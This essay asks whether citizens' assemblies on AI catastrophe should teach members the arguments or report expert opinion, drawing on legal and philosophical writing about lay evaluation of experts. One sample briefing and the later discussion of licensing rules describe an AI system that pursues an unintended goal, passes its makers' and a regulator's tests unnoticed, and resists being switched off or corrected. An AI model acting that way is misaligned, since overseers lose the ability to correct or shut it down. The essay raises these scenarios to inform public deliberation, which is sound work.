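# Briefing lay deliberators on AI catastrophe: teaching the arguments or reporting what experts believe

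## Two ways to brief a lay panel on AI catastrophe

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who study a public question and recommend what to do about it. Organisers pick members by lot and adjust the draw so that the panel resembles the population. Most assemblies have roughly 100 to 150 members and last several weekends. Public bodies have used them to consider abortion, drug policy, city planning and climate change. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* page cites an OECD count of almost 600 assemblies worldwide by November 2021.

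Political theorists and campaigners now want assemblies on artificial intelligence. Members might have to judge the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or could leave people with a severe and permanent loss of control over their own future. "AI catastrophe" means either of these outcomes. Because the claim is only that AI could cause them, a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred and a person who puts it at one in two may both accept it. Most public discussion of AI is about other harms, such as lost jobs or copied artwork.

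Few members will arrive knowing much about the subject, so every assembly has a learning phase. Members read material the organisers have prepared and hear from speakers, typically a mix of experts, interest groups and activists. They then deliberate in groups with a facilitator, and at the end they vote or agree on recommendations.

Whoever writes the briefing influences the result, whatever the subject. Curato and colleagues, who evaluated a global assembly on the climate crisis, thought its framing may have steered members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a warmer world. Members of a climate panel can at least draw on their own experience of weather, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so most of what a member believes about it on the last day will have come from the organisers' reading list and speakers.

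A recent American proposal shows how much the choice of briefing can matter. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. Council members would first go through a three-month briefing, with materials compiled by experts from government and industry. AI companies would be among those submitting constitutions, so people from the industry would help to brief the council that judges the industry's own submissions. Frazier expects a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to vet the materials, which helps but leaves open what the vetters should look for.

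### What is true, and whom to believe

Psychologists who study how the public copes with science distinguish between judging a claim and judging its source, which fits the organisers' choice. Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman start from the observation that lay people's understanding of science is bound to be limited, and that they must make decisions about matters such as medicine without a doctor's knowledge. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, a literature review, reports that Bromme and Goldman are among those who argue that people do better to judge the source when they cannot judge a scientific claim themselves.

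Bromme (2022), in *Informiertes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft* ("Informed trust in science"), calls the two routes first-hand and second-hand evaluation. In first-hand evaluation, a person asks "what is true?" and checks whether the claim is consistent and fits what she has seen and already knows. In second-hand evaluation, she asks "whom can one believe?" and checks the people who make the claim.

Bromme's example is the worry that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 might affect a person's genes in the long term. Someone without training in the field cannot settle this by thinking about it. She might say she does not understand the vaccines but trusts what Germany's public health institute says about them. Or she might look for experts she trusts to explain why the vaccines are safe, which combines the two routes.

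Second-hand evaluation need not be blind deference, because lay people can look for signs that an expert's judgement is unreliable. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* points out that an expert can be honestly mistaken, for instance because the results are still preliminary, or can have a commercial interest in being believed. The usual criteria are whether the expert has the relevant knowledge, follows the rules of the profession and has other people's interests at heart.

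*Third-hand evaluation of science-related information* (2025) still uses both terms and adds a third kind of scrutiny, of the people receiving the information. A panel's organisers need only the original two. An argument-based briefing gives members the reasons for and against a claim so that they can judge the claim itself. A deference-based briefing describes who believes the claim and how credible they are, so that members can judge whom to trust.

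### The same claim, briefed twice

Here is how an argument-based briefing on AI catastrophe might begin:

> Engineers train an AI system by rewarding good results and then test it, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. A system could therefore come to pursue a goal its makers did not intend and their tests did not reveal. Whatever the goal, the system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not pursue the goal while off. If it were also far more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to correct it. Critics reply that a trained system need not have any lasting goal, and that engineers would see smaller failures first and fix them. Which step seems weakest to you?

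A deference-based briefing on the same claim would look quite different. The statements in this one come from two opinion pieces of September 2026, Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* and Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026):

> Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, says that more senior people at AI developers are generally more concerned. Jacob Coxon spent about three years helping build AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. All three have direct knowledge of the technology. Hubinger and Marks are also paid by a company that sells it, and you may wonder how that affects what they say. President Trump has dismissed the warnings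 as exaggerated. He is not a researcher, and the United States is racing to keep its lead over China. Whose word would you rely on?

The first sample names no one and would read the same whoever wrote it. The second contains no reason why an AI system would harm anyone. A panel member could learn a good deal from it about Hubinger's position in the industry, but nothing about how a catastrophe would come about. The sample is also unfair as it stands, because the only doubter in it is a politician. An organiser would have to add researchers who think the danger is remote, and say how far their record justifies believing them.

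Real briefings usually mix the two approaches, and assembly members would often hear both from one speaker in a single answer. Coxon gave a reason as well as his credentials. He told CNN that the danger could rise sharply once AI systems can do AI research, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, because each generation could then build a more powerful successor. The comment piece in Eunews instead attributes the force of his warning to his being someone who "had helped build the systems he now fears".

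Even the most scrupulous argument-based briefing also depends on trust in its premises. Almost every member would have to take the organisers' word for the first sentence of the first sample, about how engineers make AI systems. Bromme makes a similar point about the vaccine. A person who has followed a good explanation of mRNA understands a small part of immunology, but the truth of what she has learned depends on the rest of the field. She may feel that she has judged for herself, but she still relies on the people who know the rest.

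So the dispute is over whether members should decide by the arguments or by what experts believe. The difference is clearest when the two conflict. Suppose a member finds no flaw in the argument for catastrophe, then learns that most of the relevant experts reject it. If the organisers have asked her to judge the claim, the experts' view is a good reason to re-examine the argument, but she votes on her own conclusion. If they have asked her to judge whom to trust, she votes with the experts and concludes that she has probably missed something. The same goes for a member who finds the argument silly and learns that the experts take it seriously. If organisers hand out both kinds of material without saying which should prevail, each member must decide that alone, and different members will decide differently.

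### Proposals for assemblies on AI

The choice matters in practice because some people want to put AI before lay panels. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for this in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, and the idea gained momentum in 2026.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and one of the best-known advocates of citizens' assemblies, proposed a three-stage plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). AI companies would first use their own models to consult hundreds of millions of people, which could within months produce a draft statement of what the world wants from AI. Participants in an online deliberation would then test and correct the draft. Local and national assemblies would follow, and then a global citizens' assembly could ratify, amend or replace the result.

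Her questions are mostly about values: what people want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. A member could answer these without a firm view on extinction, though someone who thinks extinction likely would surely answer them differently. Who frames the material matters in this plan too, because in the first stage a company's AI model would ask the questions and summarise the replies. Landemore grants that such models are not neutral. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which found that the models often express more extreme values than the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed.

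Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, go further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The essay appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and his rival Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Landemore and Tang doubt that such agreement can hold while Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game-theory puzzle in which every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare of his own but will chase the hare if he expects the others to desert. The hunters lack assurance that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang say that for AI, assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible, and that evaluators hired by the AI companies cannot be that witness. They propose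 a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

An assembly with that task would need some view of how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe would be, because how far to slow AI development depends on both. Members could form that view by assessing the arguments themselves or by relying on what experts believe.

Campaigners have also taken up the idea. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*, the group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. On 28 February 2026 it marched through London with PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced systems. About 300 people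 took part at the peak.

MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the marchers' coalition asked the British government for binding assemblies and, in the same statement, for a global pause on frontier research. That is legitimate, but a coalition that has already chosen a policy would be an awkward choice to write the briefing. An assembly designed by Pull the Plug also might not spend long on extinction. PauseAI UK describes its partner as focused on the existing harms of AI, though Lurken told Transformer that people can discuss present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios" together.

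As of early October 2026, no one appears to have held or commissioned a citizens' assembly on AI catastrophe, so there is no example of how organisers briefed one. The nearest precedents concern other questions, and Landemore lists several that AI companies ran or paid for. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI funded ten teams to try out ways of collecting public views. Meta's 2022 forum brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions of harassment in virtual reality. Its two later forums on generative AI covered questions such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data.

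Other efforts are at an early stage. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a standing global assembly in preparation, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies into international AI governance, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for them. Organisers still have time to decide how to brief members on catastrophe before the first panel sits.

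Those briefing a lay panel can take one of three positions. The first is to teach members the arguments and let them decide whether the claim about AI catastrophe is true. The second is to report which experts believe it and how much trust each camp deserves, and let members decide whom to follow. The third is to leave the facts to specialists and ask citizens how much risk they will accept and for what. This is close to the division of labour in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

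## The case for teaching the arguments

American courts have argued for decades about a problem much like the one an assembly on AI would face. Six to twelve ordinary people have to reach a verdict in a case that depends on science none of them understands, after hearing each side's expert contradict the other's.

Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller (1993), in *The Common Law Theory of Experts*, wrote that an expert witness might educate such a jury, so that the jurors follow her reasoning and accept or reject it for themselves, or ask for their deference, so that they accept her conclusion because of who she is. These roles are close to argument-based and deference-based briefing. Allen (1994), in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*, firmly favored education.

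### Educating a jury

Allen thinks jurors are intelligent enough but lack information. Jurors who know no toxicology could be taught enough of it to decide one case, which is far less than an expert knows. He asks only that the jury understand as a group, and he expects the more confused jurors to defer to the less confused. He knew of no real case that a jury couldn't understand with enough teaching. He thought general relativity might be too hard, but he had never heard of a verdict that depended on it.

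Allen then asks why courts make an exception for science. A bank fraud trial can last six months, and jurors may need much of that time to learn how the business worked. Nobody suggests that they should instead take an outsider's word for who is guilty. If the public will pay for such a trial, Allen sees no reason it shouldn't pay for six months of calculus, which might at least benefit society afterwards.

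Allen argues that deference to experts is either irrational or unnecessary. If jurors know too little about a field to settle a dispute in it, they also know too little to tell which expert is right. If they know enough to choose between the experts, they could settle the dispute themselves with a little more teaching. He makes an exception for knowledge that is beyond dispute, which a court should take as given, as it would the existence of Lake Michigan.

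No claim about AI catastrophe is as certain as the existence of Lake Michigan, so a panel that had to choose between rival experts would face Allen's dilemma. The panel would also be about ten times the size of a jury. By Allen's reasoning, the larger size should help, because a larger group is more likely to include people who can follow a hard point and explain it to the rest.

The lawsuit behind Allen's essay shows what people can miss when they hear only the experts' conclusion. The plaintiffs in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* blamed their limb defects on Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. No study of Bendectin and birth defects in human populations had found a statistically significant link. A juror who knew only that would probably conclude that the drug didn't cause birth defects. But the researchers had followed the usual scientific convention of accepting a link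 only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. According to a calculation in the plaintiffs' brief, even if the drug doubled the rate of birth defects, the studies had less than a 20% chance of finding a significant effect.

Scientists demand strong evidence before accepting a finding because a false discovery can mislead later research, whereas a missed one usually just prompts more tests. A civil court has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has, and it treats wrongly holding a defendant liable as no worse than wrongly clearing one. If a researcher tells a panel on AI that there is no good evidence of a coming catastrophe, members need to know what standard of evidence she is using before they decide how to respond.

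Allen regards cost as the real objection to educating jurors, and he concedes that in some cases they "would literally have to go to school", perhaps for months. An assembly that meets for a few weekends has no time for that, though Frazier's three-month briefing would come closer.

The dilemma also has a gap. A patient who cannot assess an operation can still choose sensibly between two surgeons by asking how many of their patients survived. If members could check AI experts in a similar way, they might defer rationally without understanding the field. Edward Cheng, another legal scholar, proposes the opposite of Allen's rule and would have jurors follow the consensus of the relevant experts.

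### Choosing by credentials

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Scott Brewer argues that jurors choose between experts by credentials, reputation and demeanour because they do not understand the science. He calls such a choice "epistemically arbitrary" because the jurors have no good reason to think that the expert they believed is the one who is right. To choose on better grounds, they would have to understand the aims and methods of science, which most of them do not. A verdict that depends heavily on the chosen expert is therefore often arbitrary too.

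Brewer thinks that legal systems are already committed to avoiding this, a commitment he calls intellectual due process. Officials who apply the law to a person must reach their decision by reasoning that is not arbitrary in his sense. A litigant who loses because the other side's expert had a more reassuring manner has a real grievance, even if the court followed every rule. People who would live under an assembly's recommendations could make a similar complaint, though an assembly usually only advises. The philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects to blind deference, on democratic grounds.

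Credentials help lay deliberators least when the experts on both sides have them. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes a judge who heard the Bendectin case in 1995 after the Supreme Court sent it back. He admitted that judges were "largely untrained in science" and still had to settle disputes among respected scientists in areas without a consensus. A panel might hear from two AI researchers, one worried and one not, each with a doctorate and a senior job at a leading laboratory. Their CVs would not help members choose between them, and some members would probably believe whoever seemed calmer.

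Organisers can make the same mistake before the panel meets. Erica Beecher-Monas applies the idea of intellectual due process to the judges who decide which experts a jury may hear. She argues that many of them ignore the science and follow rules of convenience, and so exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit evidence with no scientific basis. Whoever picks an assembly's speakers has a similar power, and needs to understand the arguments well enough to know which ones are worth hearing.

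But Brewer's reasoning also counts against asking lay people to judge arguments. He opens with an imaginary dispute among mathematicians over whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a dozen non-mathematicians heard from both camps and then decided. Brewer objects that this would leave the question to the people least able to answer it, and hearing the arguments would not have helped them.

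Teaching meets Brewer's objection only if members come away really understanding the subject. Allen (2015), in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, accepts this and draws the drastic conclusion that courts should not hold trials about anything experts cannot explain to a jury. An organiser who agreed with him, and who found that members could not follow the arguments about AI, would have to withdraw the question from the panel rather than ask members to defer to experts.

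### No settled field to defer to

Allen and Brewer assume that experts exist and ask how lay people should use them. Holden Karnofsky doubts that there are experts on some of the largest questions about AI. He published *AI Timelines* in September 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded several long reports on the future of AI. In the post, he asked why there was no robust expert consensus on when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He estimated a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

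Karnofsky answered that no profession specializes in forecasting AI. It might require comparing AI models with animal brains, projecting the cost of training, and studying economic growth over centuries, and no job or credential covers all of that. People who build AI systems know part of it, but he thought that relying on them alone would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also saw signs that AI researchers had not thought very hard about the question. He wasn't sure that the subject suited a university department either, since it has more in common with predicting who will win an election than with political science.

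If he is right, a panel told to follow the experts has nobody to follow. One response is to wait until such experts exist, and Karnofsky describes the sceptic who takes this view with some sympathy. The sceptic thinks that the claims sound wild and that people who believe they live at the most important moment in history are usually fooling themselves. He does not trust himself to assess the arguments, and he notices that the people making them are few, similar to one another and rather insular. He will pay attention when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached the kind of agreement that exists on climate change.

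Karnofsky has felt most of this himself and objects only to waiting for a consensus, because there may not be time. If greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently, and nobody had yet founded climate science, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to develop. Waiting could also delay the discovery of mistakes, because critics are more likely to examine a claim once people take it seriously. Karnofsky also does not see how a true claim could ever become accepted if everyone ignored claims that lacked a consensus.

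This argument is a strong reason not to ignore the question, but a weaker reason to let a panel judge it first-hand. The sceptic said that he could not assess the arguments, and learning that there are no experts does not make him better at it. The lack of experts also makes his task harder, because fewer people have looked for mistakes in what he is reading.

Karnofsky was also writing for people who have investigated the matter as far as they reasonably can. He and his colleagues spent several years on it, and they had machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists review their reports. An outside critique, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, found his forecasts reasonable in light of those reports and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. Although he thought nobody was a specialist on the overall question, Karnofsky relied on specialists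 for parts of it, and a panel could do the same. However, his post is five years old and is about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it would be catastrophic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, attacks the general idea behind deference, which he calls modest epistemology, in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) loosely describes it as a reluctance to believe one knows better than the average person. The argument for modesty is that we cannot all be better than average at judging things, and you cannot trust your own impression that you are, because a creationist has the same impression. On this view, you should give little weight to your own reasoning and go with the majority or the recognised authorities.

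Yudkowsky replies with an example about dreams. Most people who are dreaming believe they are awake. If your belief that you are awake were your only evidence, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep right now at about a third. Nobody does this, because waking experience contains plenty of other evidence, which you can use even though a dreamer could not. Similarly, a person who has checked an argument carefully has evidence that the crank lacks, even if the crank claims to have it too.

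Yudkowsky's other example is more relevant to briefing a panel. If we should follow the majority, we should believe in God, since most people do. Someone who replies that we should follow scientists on religion instead has used his own judgement to choose his authorities, and a believer could just as well choose priests. A panel member who decides whom to believe is also using her own judgement, but about people rather than AI. Yudkowsky would have her spend most of her time on AI itself and less on who is reliable.

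Yudkowsky is happy to defer to a physicist about photons, so the difficulty is knowing when to disagree with experts. Bayesian Investor thinks that people who claim to see what respected institutions have missed should have decent evidence that they are better than average. Yudkowsky believes he has such evidence about himself, after years of working on his own reasoning. But in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, he warns that sloppy thinkers will nearly always find some way to dismiss the physicists as part of a broken academic system.

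Organisers who pick members by lot have no record of how well those people have judged such questions before, and no reason to expect them to be unusually good at it. Yudkowsky's argument may justify a well-prepared individual in disagreeing with the experts, but it is a much weaker justification for a random group to do so after a few weekends of study.

### Knowing which policy would help

Assemblies are usually supposed to recommend what to do, which gives members another reason to learn the arguments. Someone who knows why people expect a catastrophe can work out which policies would make it less likely.

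Suppose a panel has to choose between two laws. The first is a licensing rule, which lets companies train any AI system but release only those that pass a regulator's safety tests. The second is a compute limit, which caps how much computation anyone may use to train a system.

Members who have heard only that some researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10% will probably want to do something. But that estimate gives them no reason to prefer one law over the other, and neither would a higher estimate or a longer list of worried researchers.

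Suppose a member has followed the argument in the first sample briefing and finds it convincing. A system with a goal that its makers' tests missed might well pass the regulator's tests too, and the company would get its licence. The licence would also come too late if the system did its damage inside the company before release. The compute limit addresses a different step in the argument, that the system is far more capable than the people overseeing it. More computation in training tends to make systems more capable. She votes for the limit because a low enough one might keep systems at a level where people can still correct them, whatever their goals.

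Another member sides with the critics, who expect engineers to see smaller failures first and fix them, but she worries that a company in a hurry will not bother. A licence suits her better than a cap because the regulator can refuse approval until the company has done the work. A cap would not stop a careless company that stayed below it, and it might deprive the public of some useful systems.

Both members can also tell when they should change their minds. If engineers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, the cap would have to be lowered to have the same effect. If researchers find a reliable way to detect a system's goals, the main objection to the licensing rule disappears. A member who backed the cap only because experts favoured it would have to wait until someone asked the experts again.

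Courts cope with change in a comparable way. Allen points out that a verdict settles a dispute between two parties without fixing the facts for anyone else, so the next court must consider new evidence. Courts found for a long time that cigarette manufacturers had breached no duty to the public, but later found that the manufacturers had breached one. An assembly normally disbands once it has reported, but if its members understand their reasons, they can include them in the recommendations so that officials can see when a reason no longer holds.

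A defender of deference could answer that organisers should also report what experts think about the policies. That would help with the two laws above. But members often draft their own proposals during the sessions, and nobody will have polled the experts on those. And if organisers add that experts prefer the cap because they distrust the tests, they have started to teach the argument.

A better answer is that members can use the arguments to understand the policies while relying on experts to judge the risk. They could learn how a catastrophe is supposed to happen, and so see which step each law would block, but rely on experts for how likely each step is. The case for the cap, for instance, depends on whether capability will keep rising with computation, which a specialist can judge far better than a panel member. The policy example is therefore a good reason not to give members only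 a list of expert opinions, but a member could accept it and still defer to experts on whether the danger is real.

### Whether hearing an argument is enough

The weakest premise in the case for teaching the arguments is that people who have heard an argument can judge it. A deliberator who finds no flaw in a short argument about AI has learned very little if she would not recognise one. To judge the argument, she would need to know what a well-informed critic would say and how a well-informed defender would reply. Any briefing has to stop somewhere, and she cannot tell whether the next reply would have been decisive.

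Allen replies that false claims "resist comprehensible explanations". He thinks junk science would be much less likely to survive in court if every expert had to explain herself fully. He offers no experiments to support this, and there is reason to doubt it, because a misleading claim can be easier to explain than the truth. In the Bendectin case, it takes one sentence to say that no study found a significant link, and several more to explain why that might mean little.

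Jurors have lawyers on each side who are paid to look for weaknesses in the other side's evidence, sometimes for months. Assembly members hear a few speakers and can question them, but many will not know what to ask. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recalls that Judge Learned Hand identified the basic difficulty in 1901. He asked how jurors could decide between two experts whose experience was foreign to their own, when courts call experts only because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". Allen believes teaching can overcome this incompetence. Whether it can do so in a few weekends depends on how well lay people tell good arguments from bad ones, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

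## The case for reporting what experts believe

The philosopher John Hardwig listed some things he believed without having the evidence for them: that cigarettes cause lung cancer, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them in one lifetime.

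Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a lay person can rationally believe a claim on an expert's word. She may have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the claim, for instance because she knows that the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig thinks this is enough, even if she could never follow the research herself. Otherwise most beliefs in a modern society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

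Hardwig also doubts that teaching can always remove the dependence on experts. Allen was willing to pay for six months of calculus so that jurors could decide for themselves, but Hardwig recalls his own "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" and suspects he might never grasp the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If physicists can reasonably trust a colleague's number without checking it, it is hard to call a panel member irrational for trusting the physicists.

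Hardwig concludes from this that a lay person may question an expert, and may even raise a devastating objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. If they reject it, she may have to accept that the objection is bad "even though it still seems good" to her. By this rule, a panel member who thought she had found the flaw in the case for AI catastrophe would have to put it to the specialists and accept their answer.

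A lay person may refuse to defer to an expert if she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig notes that such personal objections matter more to lay people than to specialists, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. A briefing that reported expert opinion but left out the experts' interests would therefore remove the main check he allows lay people.

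### When every argument is convincing

People find it hard to distrust an objection that seems good to them. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why he sometimes does. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a wildly different history of the ancient world, and thought him obviously right. Then he read the critics and thought they were obviously right, then thought the same of the replies to the critics, and so on for several more rounds.

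Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell a good argument about ancient history from a bad one, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

If a false argument would convince you as often as a true one, being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true. You do better to keep your earlier view or adopt the view of people who can tell the difference. Alexander applies this only to subjects he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive, and he still trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

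An assembly member could end up in his position within a weekend. On Saturday one speaker convinces her that advanced AI would resist correction, and on Sunday another convinces her that this is science fiction. She has learned that she is easy to persuade, and she would be wise to stop changing her mind with each speaker.

But ignoring the arguments would not make her neutral, because she would keep whatever opinion she arrived with, which may have come from a film. Alexander could defer to professional archaeologists, and his advice is much less useful to someone who has no such group to follow. It also assumes that the member cannot tell good arguments from bad, which experiments could test.

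### Choosing between rival experts

Hardwig admits that when even the best experts disagree, a lay person has no method for choosing between them. The lay person must suspend belief or, if she can't, pick a side on a non-rational basis. Allen and Brewer thought this problem made deference to experts untenable.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) tries to show that a novice who hears two experts contradict each other might have good reason to trust one more than the other, even if she has no time to become an expert herself. He identifies five kinds of evidence she could use: how the experts perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

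A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's evidence supports his conclusion, but she can notice whether he answers his opponent's points. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice first draws a conclusion about the experts and then one about the claim. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign, since a practised debater can produce them without knowing more. So a deference-based briefing could still include a debate, but members would watch it to compare the speakers.

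Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established members of a field award them to people who have mastered what the field considers basic. They cannot show that the field itself is sound. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health practitioners with impressive credentials had much less expertise than those credentials implied.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice could have learned something useful just from knowing who paid for a study. She would find it harder to detect a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to outsiders to win funding.

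Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can check some of them without already knowing the right answers, because some claims that only an expert can judge today will be easy for anyone to judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't. A novice can then also give some trust to the people that astronomer has trained or recommends.

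Checking experts' track records is a good answer to Allen's dilemma about choosing between experts, because a person who knows no astronomy can still tell who is good at predicting eclipses. Goldman concedes that a juror has no chance to look up witnesses' past predictions during a trial, but an assembly's organisers could do this for its experts in the months beforehand. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction after the event, so the organisers would have to use the same experts' predictions about smaller matters.

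Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed, and others are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with him that trying to settle the issue oneself is extremely unpromising, but doubts that lay people can reliably reach better justified judgements in such cases.

### Why ten experts may count as one

A briefing that reports expert opinion will probably include the number of experts who believe the claim. Goldman shows that this number can be very misleading when the experts did not form their opinions independently.

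He treats an expert's opinion as evidence and works out how much a listener should change her mind on hearing it. (Hardwig denied that a lay person's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that part of Hardwig's view while accepting that experts depend on one another.) Take a claim H and two experts, X and Y, who both believe it. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. After hearing both experts, the listener should multiply her odds by two ratios:

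> New odds = old odds × [P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

If Y blindly follows X, he will believe H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the last bracket are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement provides no further evidence for H.

Suppose a panel member starts at even odds on the claim. She thinks an expert judging alone would have a 75% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Learning that one such expert believes it then triples her odds.

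| What the member learns | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert believes it | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A second expert agrees, having copied the first | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A second expert agrees, having tossed a coin to decide whether to copy the first or judge alone | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| A second expert agrees, having judged alone | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Ten experts believe it, nine of whom copied the tenth, and two who judged alone do not | 1 to 3 | 25% |

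In the last row, ten experts believe the claim and two do not, yet the member should think it probably false, because the ten count as only one independent judgement and the other side has two.

Even partial copying can have this effect. Goldman points out that if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, and is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right, his agreement still adds nothing. Y's agreement adds weight only if he might have caught X's mistake, either by running a separate experiment or by listening to X's reasons and looking hard for flaws in them. An AI researcher who first read the case for catastrophe in a famous book can therefore add weight to it, provided she would have rejected it had it been wrong.

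Goldman thinks a novice can often presume that scientists are partly independent, because they criticise one another's work. The novice may therefore be right to go with the majority when almost all of them agree. But the count alone gives little guidance when opinion is more evenly divided, as it usually is in serious disputes. The count can also mislead, because people in the same field have often learned from the same few others, and campaigners sometimes manufacture agreement.

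### A checklist for citizens

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turns this kind of advice into criteria that an ordinary citizen could apply. She accepts that citizens cannot assess complex science directly, but she thinks this does not make technical policies undemocratic, provided citizens can reliably find out what trustworthy scientists agree on.

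Her criteria are expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility. She ranks expertise by closeness to the subject, from people with no scientific training, through scientists in other fields and active researchers in the field, to the field's recognised leaders. Signs of dishonesty include a conflict of interest, past fraud and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. An irresponsible expert might avoid peer review, or keep repeating a claim without answering those who have publicly refuted it. The citizen sets aside the untrustworthy and looks for a consensus among the rest.

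Anderson tries these checks on global warming and concludes that they are easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web. But global warming is a favourable case, because it has a large and well-established field whose researchers largely agree that human activity is the cause. Anderson also reports that public opinion differs from the scientific consensus, so many people evidently either do not make the checks or do not accept the result.

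An assembly could help with that, because its members have time set aside and organisers who can do the searching for them. A member would be relying on the organisers' search, but she could repeat parts of it at home, unlike an experiment in particle physics.

### Changing the question

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes building deference to experts into the law. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling in 1993, American judges have had to decide whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The jury then decides which side's experts to believe. Cheng thinks both tasks require knowledge that judges and juries lack and cannot acquire in time. He says they may not need 10,000 hours of study, but they surely need more than ten.

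His solution is to change what the court asks. At present, a jury in a case about a harmful drug has to decide whether drug A causes disease X. Under Cheng's rule, it would decide whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X. The trial would go roughly like this:

1. Each side calls expert witnesses, as now, but they testify about what their field believes.
2. The jury decides which witnesses are reporting the field's view accurately.
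3. If the field believes that the drug causes the disease, the jury must treat this as established, whatever the jurors think of the evidence.
4. The jury decides the rest of the case itself, including such matters as whether the plaintiff took the drug.

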